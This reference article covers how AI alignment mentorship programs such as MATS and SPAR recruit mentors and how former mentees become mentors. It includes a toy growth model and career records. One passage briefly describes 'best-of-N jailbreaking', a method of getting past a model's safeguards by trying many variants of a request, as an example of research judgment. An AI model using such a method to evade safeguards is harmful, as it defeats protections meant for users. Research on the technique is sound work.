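# How alignment mentees become mentors, and how the supply of mentors grows

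## What alignment research mentors do and what a new mentor must be able to do

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It is part of the wider field of AI safety and ranges from experiments on language models to mathematical work on how an artificial agent would reason.

Many newcomers enter alignment research through a mentorship program, in which a more experienced researcher supervises their project for a few months. This mentor proposes or approves the direction of the work and meets the mentee (usually called a "fellow" or "scholar") at least once a week. The programs can grow only if they find new mentors, some of whom were mentees a year or two earlier.

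### The programs

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a full-time program that brings most of its mentees to Berkeley, California, and the rest to London for 10 to 12 weeks of research. Each run of the program, called a cohort, divides into streams, in which one or more mentors supervise mentees on a shared research agenda. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and provides housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

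Mentees can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* put the acceptance rate at about 80%. In a guide for Summer 2026 applicants, MATS estimated that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, which makes up roughly 60% of fellows' time in the program, so a mentor who agrees to one summer may well end up supervising for a year.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) requires a much smaller commitment. It is remote and lasts three months. According to SPAR, mentees typically work 5 to 20 hours a week, mentors spend between 2 and 10, and a project can apply for up to $30,000 in research expenses. Many of the mentees have never done research. SPAR typically accepts mentors whose research experience matches that of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so someone can finish MATS as a mentee and apply to the next SPAR round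 as a mentor.

Smaller programs follow a similar pattern. The Pivotal Research Fellowship runs for nine weeks in person in London, with an extension of up to six months (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). The ERA AI Fellowship in Cambridge also takes people who work on AI governance.

### One project from start to end

Mentors publish descriptions of how they intend to work, which cover a project from start to finish. Mentors write these descriptions to attract applicants, so the descriptions are better evidence of what the job involves than of how well anyone does it.

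A mentored project starts with someone choosing a research problem. In SPAR, the mentor does this before any mentee is involved, by writing a proposal that fits into three months, suits a team the mentor can supervise, and explains how the work would reduce catastrophic risk from AI. MATS lets each stream decide how to choose problems. In the Summer 2026 cohort, the mentors of one cybersecurity stream planned to assign the direction and let mentees choose the tactics, while a mentor in agent foundations (mathematical and philosophical work on when people can justifiably trust an AI system) planned to discuss topics and settle on one by the second week. A stream that Anthropic coordinates opens with a session in which dozens of researchers pitch projects. Mentees spend about a week trying some out. From week two, each project has a primary mentor, normally whoever pitched it, who makes the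 main decisions and is the default source of feedback. Other supervisors can join as co-mentors.

Choosing a problem includes cutting it down to what the mentee can finish in the time available. Supervisors disagree about whether beginners are too ambitious or too cautious. One commenter on *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, a 2023 essay by a former MATS mentee, argued that beginners overvalue ambitious projects, and that a good first project teaches a lot, contributes a little and is otherwise almost as easy as possible, such as replicating a paper with better analysis. Another commenter replied that new graduate students at top computer science departments tend to play it too safe, though he granted that many early MATS mentees had probably been too ambitious. Both can be right, in which case the mentor has to work out which mistake a particular mentee is about to make. In governance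 research, the problem is often that a project has no clear reader. A supervisor at ERA warns in *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* of the mentee who spends several months on a paper of 20 to 50 pages and only then realizes that it has no target audience.

Mentors also select their mentees. A SPAR mentor decides what to ask applicants and whom to accept, if anyone. By SPAR's count, the most popular project in Fall 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. At MATS, staff first test applicants centrally. Mentors then review those who applied to their stream, often interview them or set them a work test, and rank them. MATS makes offers through a matching process that uses the rankings of both sides. Neel Nanda, who mentors work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), also selects candidates by the research they do in a trial phase. In *Neel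 Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he describes an exploration phase that ends in a research sprint, after which the roughly eight candidates with the best projects go on to the full program.

Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher who supervises junior collaborators, gives rough weights for what he looks for in them in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, driving the project's direction for 20%, clear communication for 5% and everything else for 5%. He gives execution even more weight for someone on a first project, since he often sets the direction himself. Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, has a similar preference because he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly.

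Mentors then hold weekly meetings with their mentees. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, two to three hours a week is not uncommon. One biosecurity mentor on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page offers half an hour every Monday and Thursday for strategic guidance, but not for debugging code. When a meeting goes well, according to Perez, the mentee has more results than fit into the hour and brings only those that affect a decision. The mentee then proposes the next week's steps, and Perez does little more than approve them. Few beginners can do this at first, so the mentor has to set the priorities until they can. MATS also employs research managers, who track progress and help with planning and obstacles but do not set the research direction.

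In the meeting the mentor mostly sees a plot and hears an explanation, and must decide whether to believe them. Perez gives an example from his paper on "best-of-N jailbreaking", a method of getting past a model's safeguards by trying many variants of a request. The team wanted to know how the attack's success rate changed with computing effort. They found a power law when they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate against computing effort, with both on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line. Plotting the success rate directly had not revealed the pattern, so a supervisor who accepted that first plot would have missed it. A simpler check may keep a mentee from spending a week interpreting noise. If a model has learned to sort items into two classes, its loss on test data should fall below −log(0.5), or about 0.69, which is the loss from giving each class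 a probability of one half.

Perez advises switching projects without regret once the returns diminish, and notes that people easily come to think their current direction is the only one. Switching is harder when a project has only twelve weeks. Choosing a project can take one week, and Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, with first-time authors at the long end. That leaves at most seven to nine weeks for experiments, so if a mentor recognizes a dead end three weekly meetings late, the mentee loses a third of that time or more.

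MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end, and many also aim to write a paper. Nanda meets each pair of mentees for an hour and a half a week while they write theirs, and he reports that the typical mentee publishes at least one paper as co-first author at a leading machine learning venue. His mentees went through unusually demanding selection, so a new mentor should not expect the same results. Perez finds that writing tends to expose experiments that the argument needs but nobody has run, so besides editing, the mentor has to say which of them are worth running in the days left.

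Finally, the mentor evaluates the mentee. MATS makes this a formal step in its extension decisions, which are based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work from the first twelve weeks. Less formally, many SPAR mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them onto their own teams. Mentors also act as referees for their mentees. MATS asks every applicant for two references and sends its own questions to the referees of selected candidates. These references depend on the mentor's sense of how the mentee compares with others, and a mentor who has supervised only one or two people has little basis for comparison.

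### What readiness to supervise consists of

Mentoring the project above takes several abilities that a research career does not necessarily build together. Research judgment comes first, since the mentor has to pick a question worth three months of work and notice if it stops being worth pursuing. Perez's weights suggest why a very good mentee may not have much of this judgment yet. Only 20% of the total concerns research direction, and half of that is for day-to-day direction. A mentee can therefore do extremely well by carrying out someone else's ideas quickly and reliably, but a new mentor has to start by setting the direction, which counted least before. Perez writes that he began to meet some of his own criteria only after five years of research.

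Judging someone else's work is a separate skill. A researcher who doubts her own result can draw on what she remembers about the code, the failed runs and the odd data points she threw out. With a mentee's result, she knows only what the mentee chose to show her. She has to think to ask for things the mentee may have left out, such as a baseline or a random sample of outputs. This gets harder the further the project is from her own work, and SPAR expects its more junior mentors to propose projects close to their existing research.

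A mentor who sees exactly what is wrong may still fail to explain it. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, written by a former mentee, reports that some mentors volunteered criticism while others left their mentees to guess whether silence meant approval. His own team had a mentor on another continent, and he later wished they had treated this mentor more as a collaborator and less as a boss who needed reports. He observed that distance makes it natural to hide a lack of progress. Giving feedback therefore involves some people management, because it depends on what the mentee is willing to reveal.

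*What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders* (2026), an essay by a scientist in the AI safety community, treats prompt and open reporting of negative results as one of the best signs that a team feels safe. Its examples of bad management mostly involve too much control. One technical manager in London had the team write each morning what they would achieve that day, write again each evening, and prepare slides for the weekly one-to-one. A nervous first-time mentor could easily do something similar out of diligence. Mentors can also give too little direction. The former MATS mentee saw people falter at the start of the program because they were waiting for direction from mentors who wanted them to find their own and had not always made that clear. Each essay relies on one person's observations, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

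The last requirement is time, which junior researchers often have more of than senior ones. If Nanda's eight or so mentees work in pairs, his weekly check-ins take six hours, not counting any time spent reading drafts or answering messages. SPAR now requires at least two hours a week from mentors, up from one in an older call for mentors. One commenter on *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, who was about to mentor for MATS, described himself as one of its most junior mentors, with about four years of machine learning research, including a little over two in AI safety. He had co-mentored two larger projects and supervised about five people on smaller ones. He offered a more collaborative relationship and help with things like code review, which some senior mentors might be too busy to provide.

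A good researcher may be ready for only some parts of mentoring. Programs and employers can judge research ability from papers, but few people outside a project see how its mentor ran the meetings. The former MATS mentee said that mentors "will have been selected far more for their research than for their mentoring". That was one participant's impression in 2023, but it fits how research careers work, since a person can publish for years without supervising anyone.

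### The present scale

MATS announced Summer 2026 as its largest cohort to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. According to its *Summer 2025* page, that cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to mentor. The number of mentors grew by about three quarters and the number of fellows by less than a quarter, so the ratio fell from 1.7 fellows per mentor to 1.2. Each mentee may not get more attention, however, because co-mentors share projects and some of them attend meetings only as needed.

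MATS has moved to three fellowships a year to expand its capacity. Its first autumn cohort began on September 28, 2026, and the winter cohort starts on January 19, 2027. The announcements don't include a headcount for either. With a third cohort each year, MATS must either find more mentors or ask the same ones to mentor more often.

SPAR has grown faster. Its organizer, Kairos, reported 80 projects and 309 mentees for Fall 2025, and the Spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. At the same ratio of mentees to projects, the spring round would have about 500 mentees. Kairos expected no further round before fall 2026.

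The pool of former mentees looks large compared with this demand. MATS alone counts 631 alumni, and it reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Whether former mentees can relieve the shortage of senior researchers that organizations in the field report depends on how many of them become mentors, how soon they do, and whether newly senior researchers can do the whole job described above or only the parts their own research has taught them. If programs add mentors faster than those mentors gain experience, the average quality of supervision may fall, a problem that the following sections call quality dilution. How large that problem is, and whether training, co-mentoring or better selection can reduce it, are empirical questions.

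## The arithmetic of a growing mentor pool

How fast a program can add mentors depends on how many mentees each mentor takes, how many of those mentees become mentors, how long that takes, and how many mentors drop out in the meantime. The model below combines these quantities in one equation. It is an illustration made for this reference, and no program has fitted it to data. It can show which changes matter most, but its growth rates are not forecasts.

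### The model

Time runs in cohorts, and M(t) is the number of mentors in cohort t:

M(t) = (1 − a) M(t − 1) + p s M(t − k) + R

A share a of the previous cohort's mentors leave, so (1 − a) M(t − 1) remain. Former mentees join them. Each of the M(t − k) mentors active k cohorts ago had s mentees, and a fraction p of those mentees become mentors now. Another R mentors come from outside, for instance from universities or companies, without having been mentees in the program. We call p the conversion share and k the lag.

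The equation leaves a lot out. In it, every mentee who becomes a mentor does so after exactly k cohorts, but the time varies among real mentees. It also treats mentors as taking part in every cohort until they leave for good, although in practice some skip one and come back.

With R = 0, the pool has to reproduce itself. It eventually settles into growth by a constant factor g per cohort, so M(t) is proportional to g^t. Substituting this and dividing both sides by g^(t − k) gives

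g^k = (1 − a) g^(k − 1) + p s

When the pool's size is constant, g = 1 and the equation reduces to p s = a, which means that each mentor's mentees supply just enough new mentors to replace those who leave. The lag no longer appears in the equation, so a pool that trains too few replacements shrinks no matter how quickly they become mentors.

Suppose a program runs two cohorts a year, loses 10% of its mentors each cohort and gives each mentor 1.2 mentees, the ratio MATS announced for Summer 2026. The mentor pool stays the same size if one mentee in twelve becomes a mentor. If one in five does (p = 0.2) and the lag is two years (k = 4), then g is about 1.087, and the pool grows by about 18% a year. The table compares this baseline with three changes, each made separately.

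| Scenario | Growth per cohort | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18% |
| Lag of one year instead of two | 11.5% | 24% |
| 5% of mentors leave per cohort instead of 10% | 12.1% | 26% |
| 40% of mentees become mentors instead of 20% | 18.7% | 41% |

In this example, the share of mentees who become mentors matters more than how quickly they do so. A pool of 100 mentors supervises 120 mentees, of whom 24 become mentors. With a two-year lag, the 24 join a pool that has grown to about 128. They add 18.7%, departures take away 10%, and the pool grows by 8.7%. With a one-year lag, the same 24 join a pool of about 112 and add 21.5%. Doubling the conversion share while keeping the two-year lag produces 48 new mentors, who add 28.7% even though the pool has grown to 167 before they join. Cutting the lag from two years to one has the same effect as raising the conversion share from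 20% to about 25%.

How quickly mentees become mentors matters more when the mentor pool is growing very fast. If a program wants 80% more mentors every year, each additional year of lag multiplies the share of mentees who must become mentors by 1.8.

MATS's move from two cohorts a year to three speeds up the growth of the mentor pool only if mentors take part in more cohorts a year. If every mentor takes 1.2 mentees in each of the three cohorts, and the lag and the yearly rate of departures stay the same, growth rises from 18% to about 29% a year. If each mentor skips one cohort a year, they train as many people a year as before, and growth stays near 18%.

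### What the growth of MATS implies

The number of MATS mentors has grown much faster than in any row of that table. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 7 mentors for its first full-scale program. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues name 23 in a retrospective on the Winter 2023–24 cohort. MATS's breakdown of mentors by research area adds up to 38 for Winter 2024–25.

| Cohort | Mentees | Mentors | Mentees per mentor |
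|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Going from 23 mentors to 100 in two and a half years is growth of about 34% per cohort, or roughly 80% a year. For former mentees alone to have supplied this growth, 89% of mentees would have had to become mentors, assuming 1.2 mentees per mentor, a two-year lag and 10% departures. That estimate is too pessimistic, because anyone who had waited two years by Summer 2026 was a mentee when each mentor had more mentees. The required share is about 40% at 2.7 mentees per mentor and 53% at 2.0. With a one-year lag, it falls to 22% at 2.7 mentees per mentor and 49% at 1.2.

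A cruder count gives a minimum without assuming any ratio. Shortly before Winter 2024–25, MATS had supported 344 mentees. If a tenth of mentors leave each cohort, about 14 of the 23 from Winter 2023–24 would remain in Summer 2026, leaving 86 places to fill. If mentees take two years to become mentors, a quarter of those 344 people would have to be mentoring at MATS at the same time to fill them all.

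MATS has recruited heavily from outside. At a conversion share of 20% and a two-year lag, outsiders must supply about half of all new mentors in the model if each mentor has 2.7 mentees, and more than three quarters if each has 1.2. The mentors MATS currently lists include a University of Oxford group leader in protein chemistry and the co-founder of a biotech start-up. MATS's growth is weak evidence about how readily mentees become mentors, because a program can grow this fast by recruiting people who trained elsewhere.

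The 80% figure is also uncertain. Rocket and colleagues give 20 mentors at the start of their retrospective and 23 further down, and using 20 raises the growth rate to about 90%. Co-mentors could lower the estimate. When MATS calculated mentees per mentor for Winter 2024–25, it counted two people who co-mentored the same mentees as one mentor, but the 100 announced for Summer 2026 may include co-mentors separately. If a quarter of the 100 would not have appeared in the earlier count, growth falls to about 60% a year.

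The number of mentees is easier to count, and it rose by only about 29% a year over the same period. The falling ratio of mentees to mentors also slows the production of future mentors. If 20% of mentees become mentors after two years, a pool with 2.7 mentees per mentor would grow by about 46% a year, compared with 18% for a pool with 1.2.

Mentors might be willing to take more mentees. The 87 people who applied to mentor in Winter 2024–25 expected to accept 223 mentees in total, or about 2.6 each, for a cohort that MATS had planned at 80. But in a survey of the previous winter's mentors, 95% indicated that an additional mentee would have taken time away from their own projects.

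### New mentors and quality dilution

The model also gives the share of mentors who are new in any cohort. If the pool grows by a factor g, the previous cohort had M(t)/g mentors, and a fraction 1 − a of them remain. The share of new mentors is therefore

1 − (1 − a)/g

In a stable pool that loses 10% of its mentors each cohort, 10% of mentors are new. That share is 17% in the baseline above and rises to 24% if the conversion share doubles. If the pool grows at MATS's pace of 34% per cohort, it is 33%. Halving departures is the only change in the first table that speeds up growth and also lowers the share of new mentors, to 15%.

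In Winter 2023–24, 16 of MATS's 23 mentors, or 70%, were new to the program. Seven returned, including Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger. The share of new mentors was about twice what the formula gives at MATS's average pace, so either the pool was growing faster at the time or mentors were dropping out at a much higher rate than 10%. If growth was 34%, about 59% of the previous cohort's mentors must have been missing. Permanent losses on this scale would matter a great deal, since the baseline pool shrinks once more than 24% of mentors leave per cohort. But a mentor who skips a MATS cohort may well be supervising somewhere else. Some of that winter's mentors said they would have mentored for another program if they had not mentored for MATS.

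Many of the 16 mentors new to MATS had supervised elsewhere, so the 70% figure makes the mentors look less experienced than they were. Gary Abel, a biosecurity researcher on MATS's current list, had already mentored for SPAR, ERA, MATS and another fellowship, and each program would have counted him as new at some point.

Mentors with only one previous cohort also have little experience. The share of mentors with fewer than four previous cohorts is 1 − ((1 − a)/g)^4, which is 53% in the baseline and 80% at MATS's pace. If learning to supervise takes two years, most mentors in a fast-growing pool are still learning.

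The formula also gives a rough size for quality dilution, the fall in average supervision quality when mentors arrive faster than experience builds up. Suppose new mentors supervise worse than experienced ones by some amount d. If growth accelerates from 18% to 80% a year, the share of new mentors rises from 17% to 33%, and average quality falls by about 0.16d. Quality then stays at that lower level while growth remains at 80%, because the share of new mentors stays constant. Later sections cover the survey and observational evidence on how large d is and whether the gap exists at all.

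The average can fall without leaving anyone worse off, because some mentees of new mentors would otherwise have had no mentor. Of the Winter 2023–24 mentees, 24% said they might have spent the winter on independent alignment research without one.

Some people worry that the damage from fast growth is worse than this. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, argues for expanding the field. A commenter replied with "Eternal September", the name for the period when a constant flow of newcomers overwhelmed the customs of Usenet, an early internet forum. If a field grows slowly enough, newcomers can absorb its knowledge before they pass it on. The commenter's argument suggests that there is a critical growth rate. The formula doesn't include one, because the share of new mentors rises smoothly with g. A critical rate could exist if new mentors learn mainly from experienced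 ones, who have time to help only a few of them.

Supervision can get worse as the mentor pool grows for reasons other than inexperience. An experienced mentor with too many mentees has less time for each, and a capable mentor may be a poor match for a particular mentee. In an alumni survey, MATS found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very limited time for their mentees or less mentoring experience. The survey does not show how much each factor contributed.

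Individual complaints from Winter 2023–24 are mostly about time and matching. The median mentee reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week. One mentee's remote mentor met them once a week for 20 to 30 minutes in the last two or three weeks. Another called their mentor brilliant and encouraging but wanted her to be more involved in the project. A third realized too late that one of their mentors wanted them to write code without asking about the larger purpose. More mentoring experience might have helped in the last case, but it would not have given the other two mentors more time.

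Adding new mentors to a program lowers their average experience, while giving existing mentors more mentees reduces the time each mentee gets. MATS has mostly added mentors, so its mentees should not be short of time unless the newer mentors offer fewer hours. Matches may be worse when a mentor attracts few suitable applicants. In Winter 2023–24, the most selective MATS mentor accepted 2.6% of applicants and the least selective accepted 33%.

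Changes in the mentees can look like changes in supervision. Another commenter on Kidd's essay claimed that the median MATS participant had become weaker over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of the program half could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores had consistently improved. Someone who had attended two cohorts two years apart thought quality had slipped slightly, although the earlier cohort also had more very weak participants. The disagreement is partly about what makes a good participant, and none of these observations isolates the effect of mentors. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had already applied to earlier cohorts.

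### Whether the shortage corrects itself

One view is that the shortage of mentors is temporary. The field now has many junior people who will be senior in ten years, so someone who trains today to become a mentor may find that there are already plenty by the time they are ready.

The number of applicants does not appear in the equation. Only the s M(t − k) people who had a mentor can become mentors through the program. An applicant whom every program rejects adds nothing to the future supply of mentors unless they become senior in some other way and join through R. More applicants can still help indirectly by letting programs choose people who are more likely to supervise later, which raises p, or who need less attention, which allows a higher s.

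The usual reply, that juniors do not become seniors without supervision, is right about people who need an apprenticeship and cannot get one, but it does not apply to everyone a program turns away. Kidd writes that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many drop out, and that it often requires an apprenticeship under a mentor, and mentors are scarce. He says this is partly because much of the knowledge is hard to write down. But he also describes many of the applicants MATS rejects as very proficient researchers or engineers. Some of them will presumably become senior through a doctorate or an industry job, as many outside recruits did.

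Employers could offer another route, but they face the same shortage. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It describes a scarcity of senior people who can supervise, and reports that each can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality degrades. Organizations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision, so a surplus of juniors can persist without turning into a supply of seniors. MATS had been running for about four years by the time of the interviews, so the shortage had not corrected itself quickly. However, the report is a synthesis of impressions and doesn't measure whether the shortage had eased.

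The interviewed organizations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of that work. This would reduce the demand for supervision, but it would leave fewer people who could later become mentors.

For the shortage to shrink, the number of mentors has to grow faster than the number of people who want one. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from prospective mentees 1.8-fold. These rates suggest a shrinking shortage only if MATS keeps accepting a similar share of mentor applicants, and that share fell from 100% in Summer 2022 to 27% for the winter 2026 cohort. If most of the rejected applicants could supervise well, the shortage is of money or places rather than mentors. Rocket and colleagues give some support to both explanations.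 They describe mentor time as the limiting constraint, but also report that they lacked the funding to admit as many mentees as the selected mentors wanted.

Without outside recruits, the mentor pool cannot keep up with applications that grow by 80% a year. At the model's growth rates of 18% to 41%, the number of applicants per mentor would rise by between 28% and 53% a year. Applications cannot grow that fast forever, and once they level off, a mentor pool growing by 18% a year doubles in a little over four years. The optimistic view may be right in the long run if enough mentees become mentors to keep the pool above break-even, but it is less helpful to a program that wants to expand soon. An episode of the podcast BlueDot Stories mentions plans for MATS to grow tenfold again. With a constant number of mentees per mentor, and former mentees as the only new mentors, this would take about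 14 years at the baseline rate and nearly seven with twice the conversion share.

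## Career records: how soon former mentees have become mentors

The growth model depends on what share of mentees become mentors and how long they take. Neither MATS nor SPAR seems to have published either figure. MATS has named its mentors for some cohorts and publishes short biographies of some alumni, so individual careers give a partial answer.

The table lists six people who were mentees at MATS and later mentored there or in another program. The interval runs from the start of their cohort as mentees to the start of the first cohort they mentored. Where the second date is uncertain, the table gives the longest possible interval.

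| Person | Mentee | Mentor | Work in between | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Cloud | MATS, Summer 2024 | MATS co-mentor, Winter 2024–25 | Research in his mentor's stream | About 6 months |
| Jesse Hoogland | MATS, Winter 2022–23 | MATS, Winter 2023–24 | Conferences that led to the research agenda of Timaeus | About 1 year |
| Jessica Rumbelow | MATS, Summer 2023 or earlier | MATS, Winter 2023–24 | Founded Leap Labs | 6 months to 2 years |
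| Joseph Bloom | MATS, Winter 2023–24 | LASR Labs, date uncertain | Interpretability software | Under 3 years |
| Marius Hobbhahn | MATS, Winter 2022–23 | MATS, by January 2026 | Founded Apollo Research | At most 3 years |
| Nina Panickssery | MATS, Summer 2023 | SPAR and MATS, dates uncertain | Research at Anthropic | At most about 3 years |

Only Cloud's and Hoogland's intervals are reasonably precise. Alex Turner, who supervised Cloud, writes that Cloud "went from mentee to co-mentor in one round". Hoogland was a mentee in MATS's third program, and Rocket and colleagues list him among the new mentors of the fifth, a year later. He may have supervised people elsewhere before that, which would make his interval shorter.

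The evidence for the other four is looser. MATS counts Leap Labs among the start-ups its alumni co-founded, and Rumbelow was a new mentor in the fifth program, so she must have been a mentee in one of the first four. The same announcement, for a program whose applications closed on January 18, 2026, already describes Hobbhahn as an alumnus and mentor. Bloom supervised the interpretability paper *A is for Absorption* at LASR Labs, another AI safety research program, but MATS's biography of him doesn't say when. We know his interval is under three years only because his MATS cohort started less than three years ago.

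The intervals also depend on the starting point. Hoogland stayed on for the extension after his cohort, so he became a mentor well under a year after he stopped being a mentee. Other people are mentees more than once. One alumnus whom MATS features worked under a SPAR mentor and then a MATS mentor, and another did two MATS cohorts in a row with different mentors. If either of them becomes a mentor, the interval will be longer counted from the first program than from the last.

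Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, mentored three of the six (Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Panickssery), so the cases are less independent than they look. He may be unusually good at choosing or training future mentors, or his former mentees may just be better known.

### Routes from mentee to mentor

Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Rumbelow all helped start an organization. Founders of a research organization choose its direction and usually supervise its staff, so they practise much of a mentor's job before any program asks them to mentor. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In Winter 2023–24, mentors thought 16% of the 56 mentees they evaluated could found a new AI safety research organization. Founding an organization is therefore an option for only a minority of mentees, but both known alumni among that winter's mentors had done so.

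A job on a safety team is a more common next step. In a MATS survey of alumni from its first four programs, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control. Panickssery, for example, joined Anthropic after MATS and has since mentored several cohorts at SPAR and MATS. Someone in a job like hers can start mentoring by pitching a single project in the MATS stream that Anthropic coordinates, without setting up their own stream.

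The 29% of respondents who did alignment research independently have no employer or team to bring them into mentoring. Bloom's case suggests that public work can make up for this. According to MATS, he maintained one widely used interpretability package, TransformerLens, and wrote another. He seems to have mentored at LASR before taking his current job as head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

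Cloud took the fastest route in the table by staying in his mentor's group. He did not need his own research agenda, and Turner continued to run the stream. Turner tells applicants on his page to expect a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes with him and only sporadic meetings with Cloud. But on the same page, a mentee from Cloud's first cohort as co-mentor recalls working closely with Cloud and says he learned from him how to design experiments, run them efficiently and write well. Turner uses the page to recruit mentees, so the praise is selective, but it does show that Cloud was doing substantial supervision six months after being a mentee himself.

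None of the six clearly did a doctorate between being a mentee and becoming a mentor. The closest example of that route is Johannes Treutlein, who was a MATS mentee in Summer 2022, started a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. His MATS biography does not mention any mentoring. Several respondents to the alumni survey had also returned to a doctorate or started one. They may become mentors later than people who took jobs, although they would not need to finish their doctorates first, since SPAR invited graduate students to apply as mentors for Fall 2025.

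Some alumni become mentees again. Turner reports that several of his former mentees went on to Anthropic's fellowship. Others take on a small part of a mentor's work early. In Winter 2023–24, for example, MATS alumni graded the mentees' research plans, which gave the alumni practice in judging other people's projects without being responsible for the results.

### The share who become mentors

MATS's published alumni figures cover jobs, publications and start-ups. The survey of alumni from its first four programs does not include how many had mentored anyone, though one respondent who was building a team wrote that they planned to provide mentorship.

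Comparing a list of MATS mentors with known MATS alumni gives a lower bound on how many mentors were once mentees. The Winter 2023–24 list has 23 mentors, 16 of them new to mentoring at MATS. The known alumni are the 12 people MATS features on its website, plus the founders it has publicly identified as alumni. Two of these alumni, Hoogland and Rumbelow, are on the mentor list, so at least 9% of that winter's mentors, and at least one in eight of the new ones, had been MATS mentees.

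To work out what share of alumni this is, we need to know how many could have become mentors by then. The 72 survey respondents were 46% of the alumni of the first four programs, which implies about 157 alumni. A 2024 conference agenda, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, gives 213 mentees for the first five programs. Subtracting the 63 from the fifth leaves 150, so the two counts roughly agree.

Two mentors out of 157 alumni is 1.3%. Hobbhahn and Panickssery also came from the first four programs, and adding them raises the minimum to 2.5%. This is far below the one in twelve needed to keep the model's mentor pool the same size, but the real share could easily be above that, because the list of known alumni leaves out most of the people who might match. Neel Nanda alone has worked with about 60 MATS mentees, and Bloom is the only one of them in the table.

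Each program has only so many places for mentors, which also limits the share of alumni who can mentor there. If all 16 new mentors in Winter 2023–24 had been alumni, they would have been only about 10% of the people who had finished the first four programs. By the time it advertised Summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors. If the number of mentors was close to 100, fewer than a quarter of fellows could have mentored at MATS by then, even if every mentor had started as a fellow.

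MATS turns away most people who apply to mentor, so a low share of alumni becoming mentors there does not show that they are unready to supervise. A count that covers only MATS will also miss people who mentor elsewhere. Bloom mentored at LASR Labs, for instance, and Panickssery at SPAR as well as MATS. The share of alumni who become mentors could therefore be much higher across the whole field than at any one program.

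More recent lists have added little so far. Of ten people on a MATS page of 2026 mentors, none mentions having been a MATS mentee. But most of the ten work on biosecurity, which probably has few MATS alumni, since more than half of the mentees' final presentations in Winter 2023–24 were on interpretability.

### Two biases in the record

People who became mentors are easier to find than people who did not. Of the 12 alumni on MATS's website, four are known to have mentored: Bloom, Hoogland, Hobbhahn and Panickssery. The 12 are not a typical sample, so they don't show that a third of all mentees become mentors.

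Suppose a program has 200 alumni, 20 of whom have become mentors, and its website features four of those mentors and eight of the other alumni. A third of the people on the page are then mentors, although the real share is 10%. A program has good reason to favor mentors, since the page is meant to attract applicants and successful alumni do that best. The same preference probably makes the intervals on the page shorter than is typical, because a mentee who becomes a mentor within six months makes a better story than one who takes four years.

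The other bias would remain even with a complete list of mentors. Recent mentees have had time to become mentors only if they did so quickly, so a count made today misses the slower ones. In a hypothetical program, 20% of each year's mentees eventually become mentors. Equal numbers of them take one, two, three and four years, so the true average is 2.5 years. The program grows by about a third each year, and someone counts its mentors in 2026.

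| Year as mentee | Mentees | Will ever mentor | Mentors by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2023 | 140 | 28 | 21 |
| 2024 | 180 | 36 | 18 |
| 2025 | 240 | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 660 | 132 | 71 |

The count includes 71 mentors, or 11% of all mentees, when the true share is 20%. Their average interval is about 1.8 years instead of 2.5, and almost half of them took only one year. Most of this error would occur even if the program stayed at 100 mentees every year, when the observed average would be 2 years. Growth makes the error worse by giving more weight to the latest mentees, who are counted only if they became mentors after one year.

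About two thirds of MATS's current count of 631 alumni were mentees in Summer 2024 or later, if that count uses the same definition as the earlier count of 213. None of these recent alumni has had much more than two years to become a mentor. The change to three cohorts a year will keep adding alumni who have had even less time.

A program could remove most of this bias with records it already has. For each interval, it would count only the mentees it has followed for at least that long. In the example, 33 of all 660 mentees became mentors after one year, which is 5%. Only the 420 mentees from 2022 to 2024 have been followed for two years, and 21 of them became mentors after exactly two years, again 5%. The same calculation gives 12 out of 240 for three years and 5 out of 100 for four. The four results add up to the true 20%, and because they are equal, the average interval is the true 2.5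 years. With real data, the figures for the longest intervals would be the least certain, because they depend on the oldest and smallest cohorts.

The example also gives a way to check the model's baseline, in which 20% of mentees become mentors. If they took as long to do so as in the example, about 11% of MATS's 446 fellows, or nearly 50 people, would already have mentored by the time MATS advertised Summer 2026. If they had all mentored at MATS, they would have made up close to half of its mentors up to that point. Public biographies show only a few such people. Someone with MATS's full list of alumni could check in an afternoon whether there are more.

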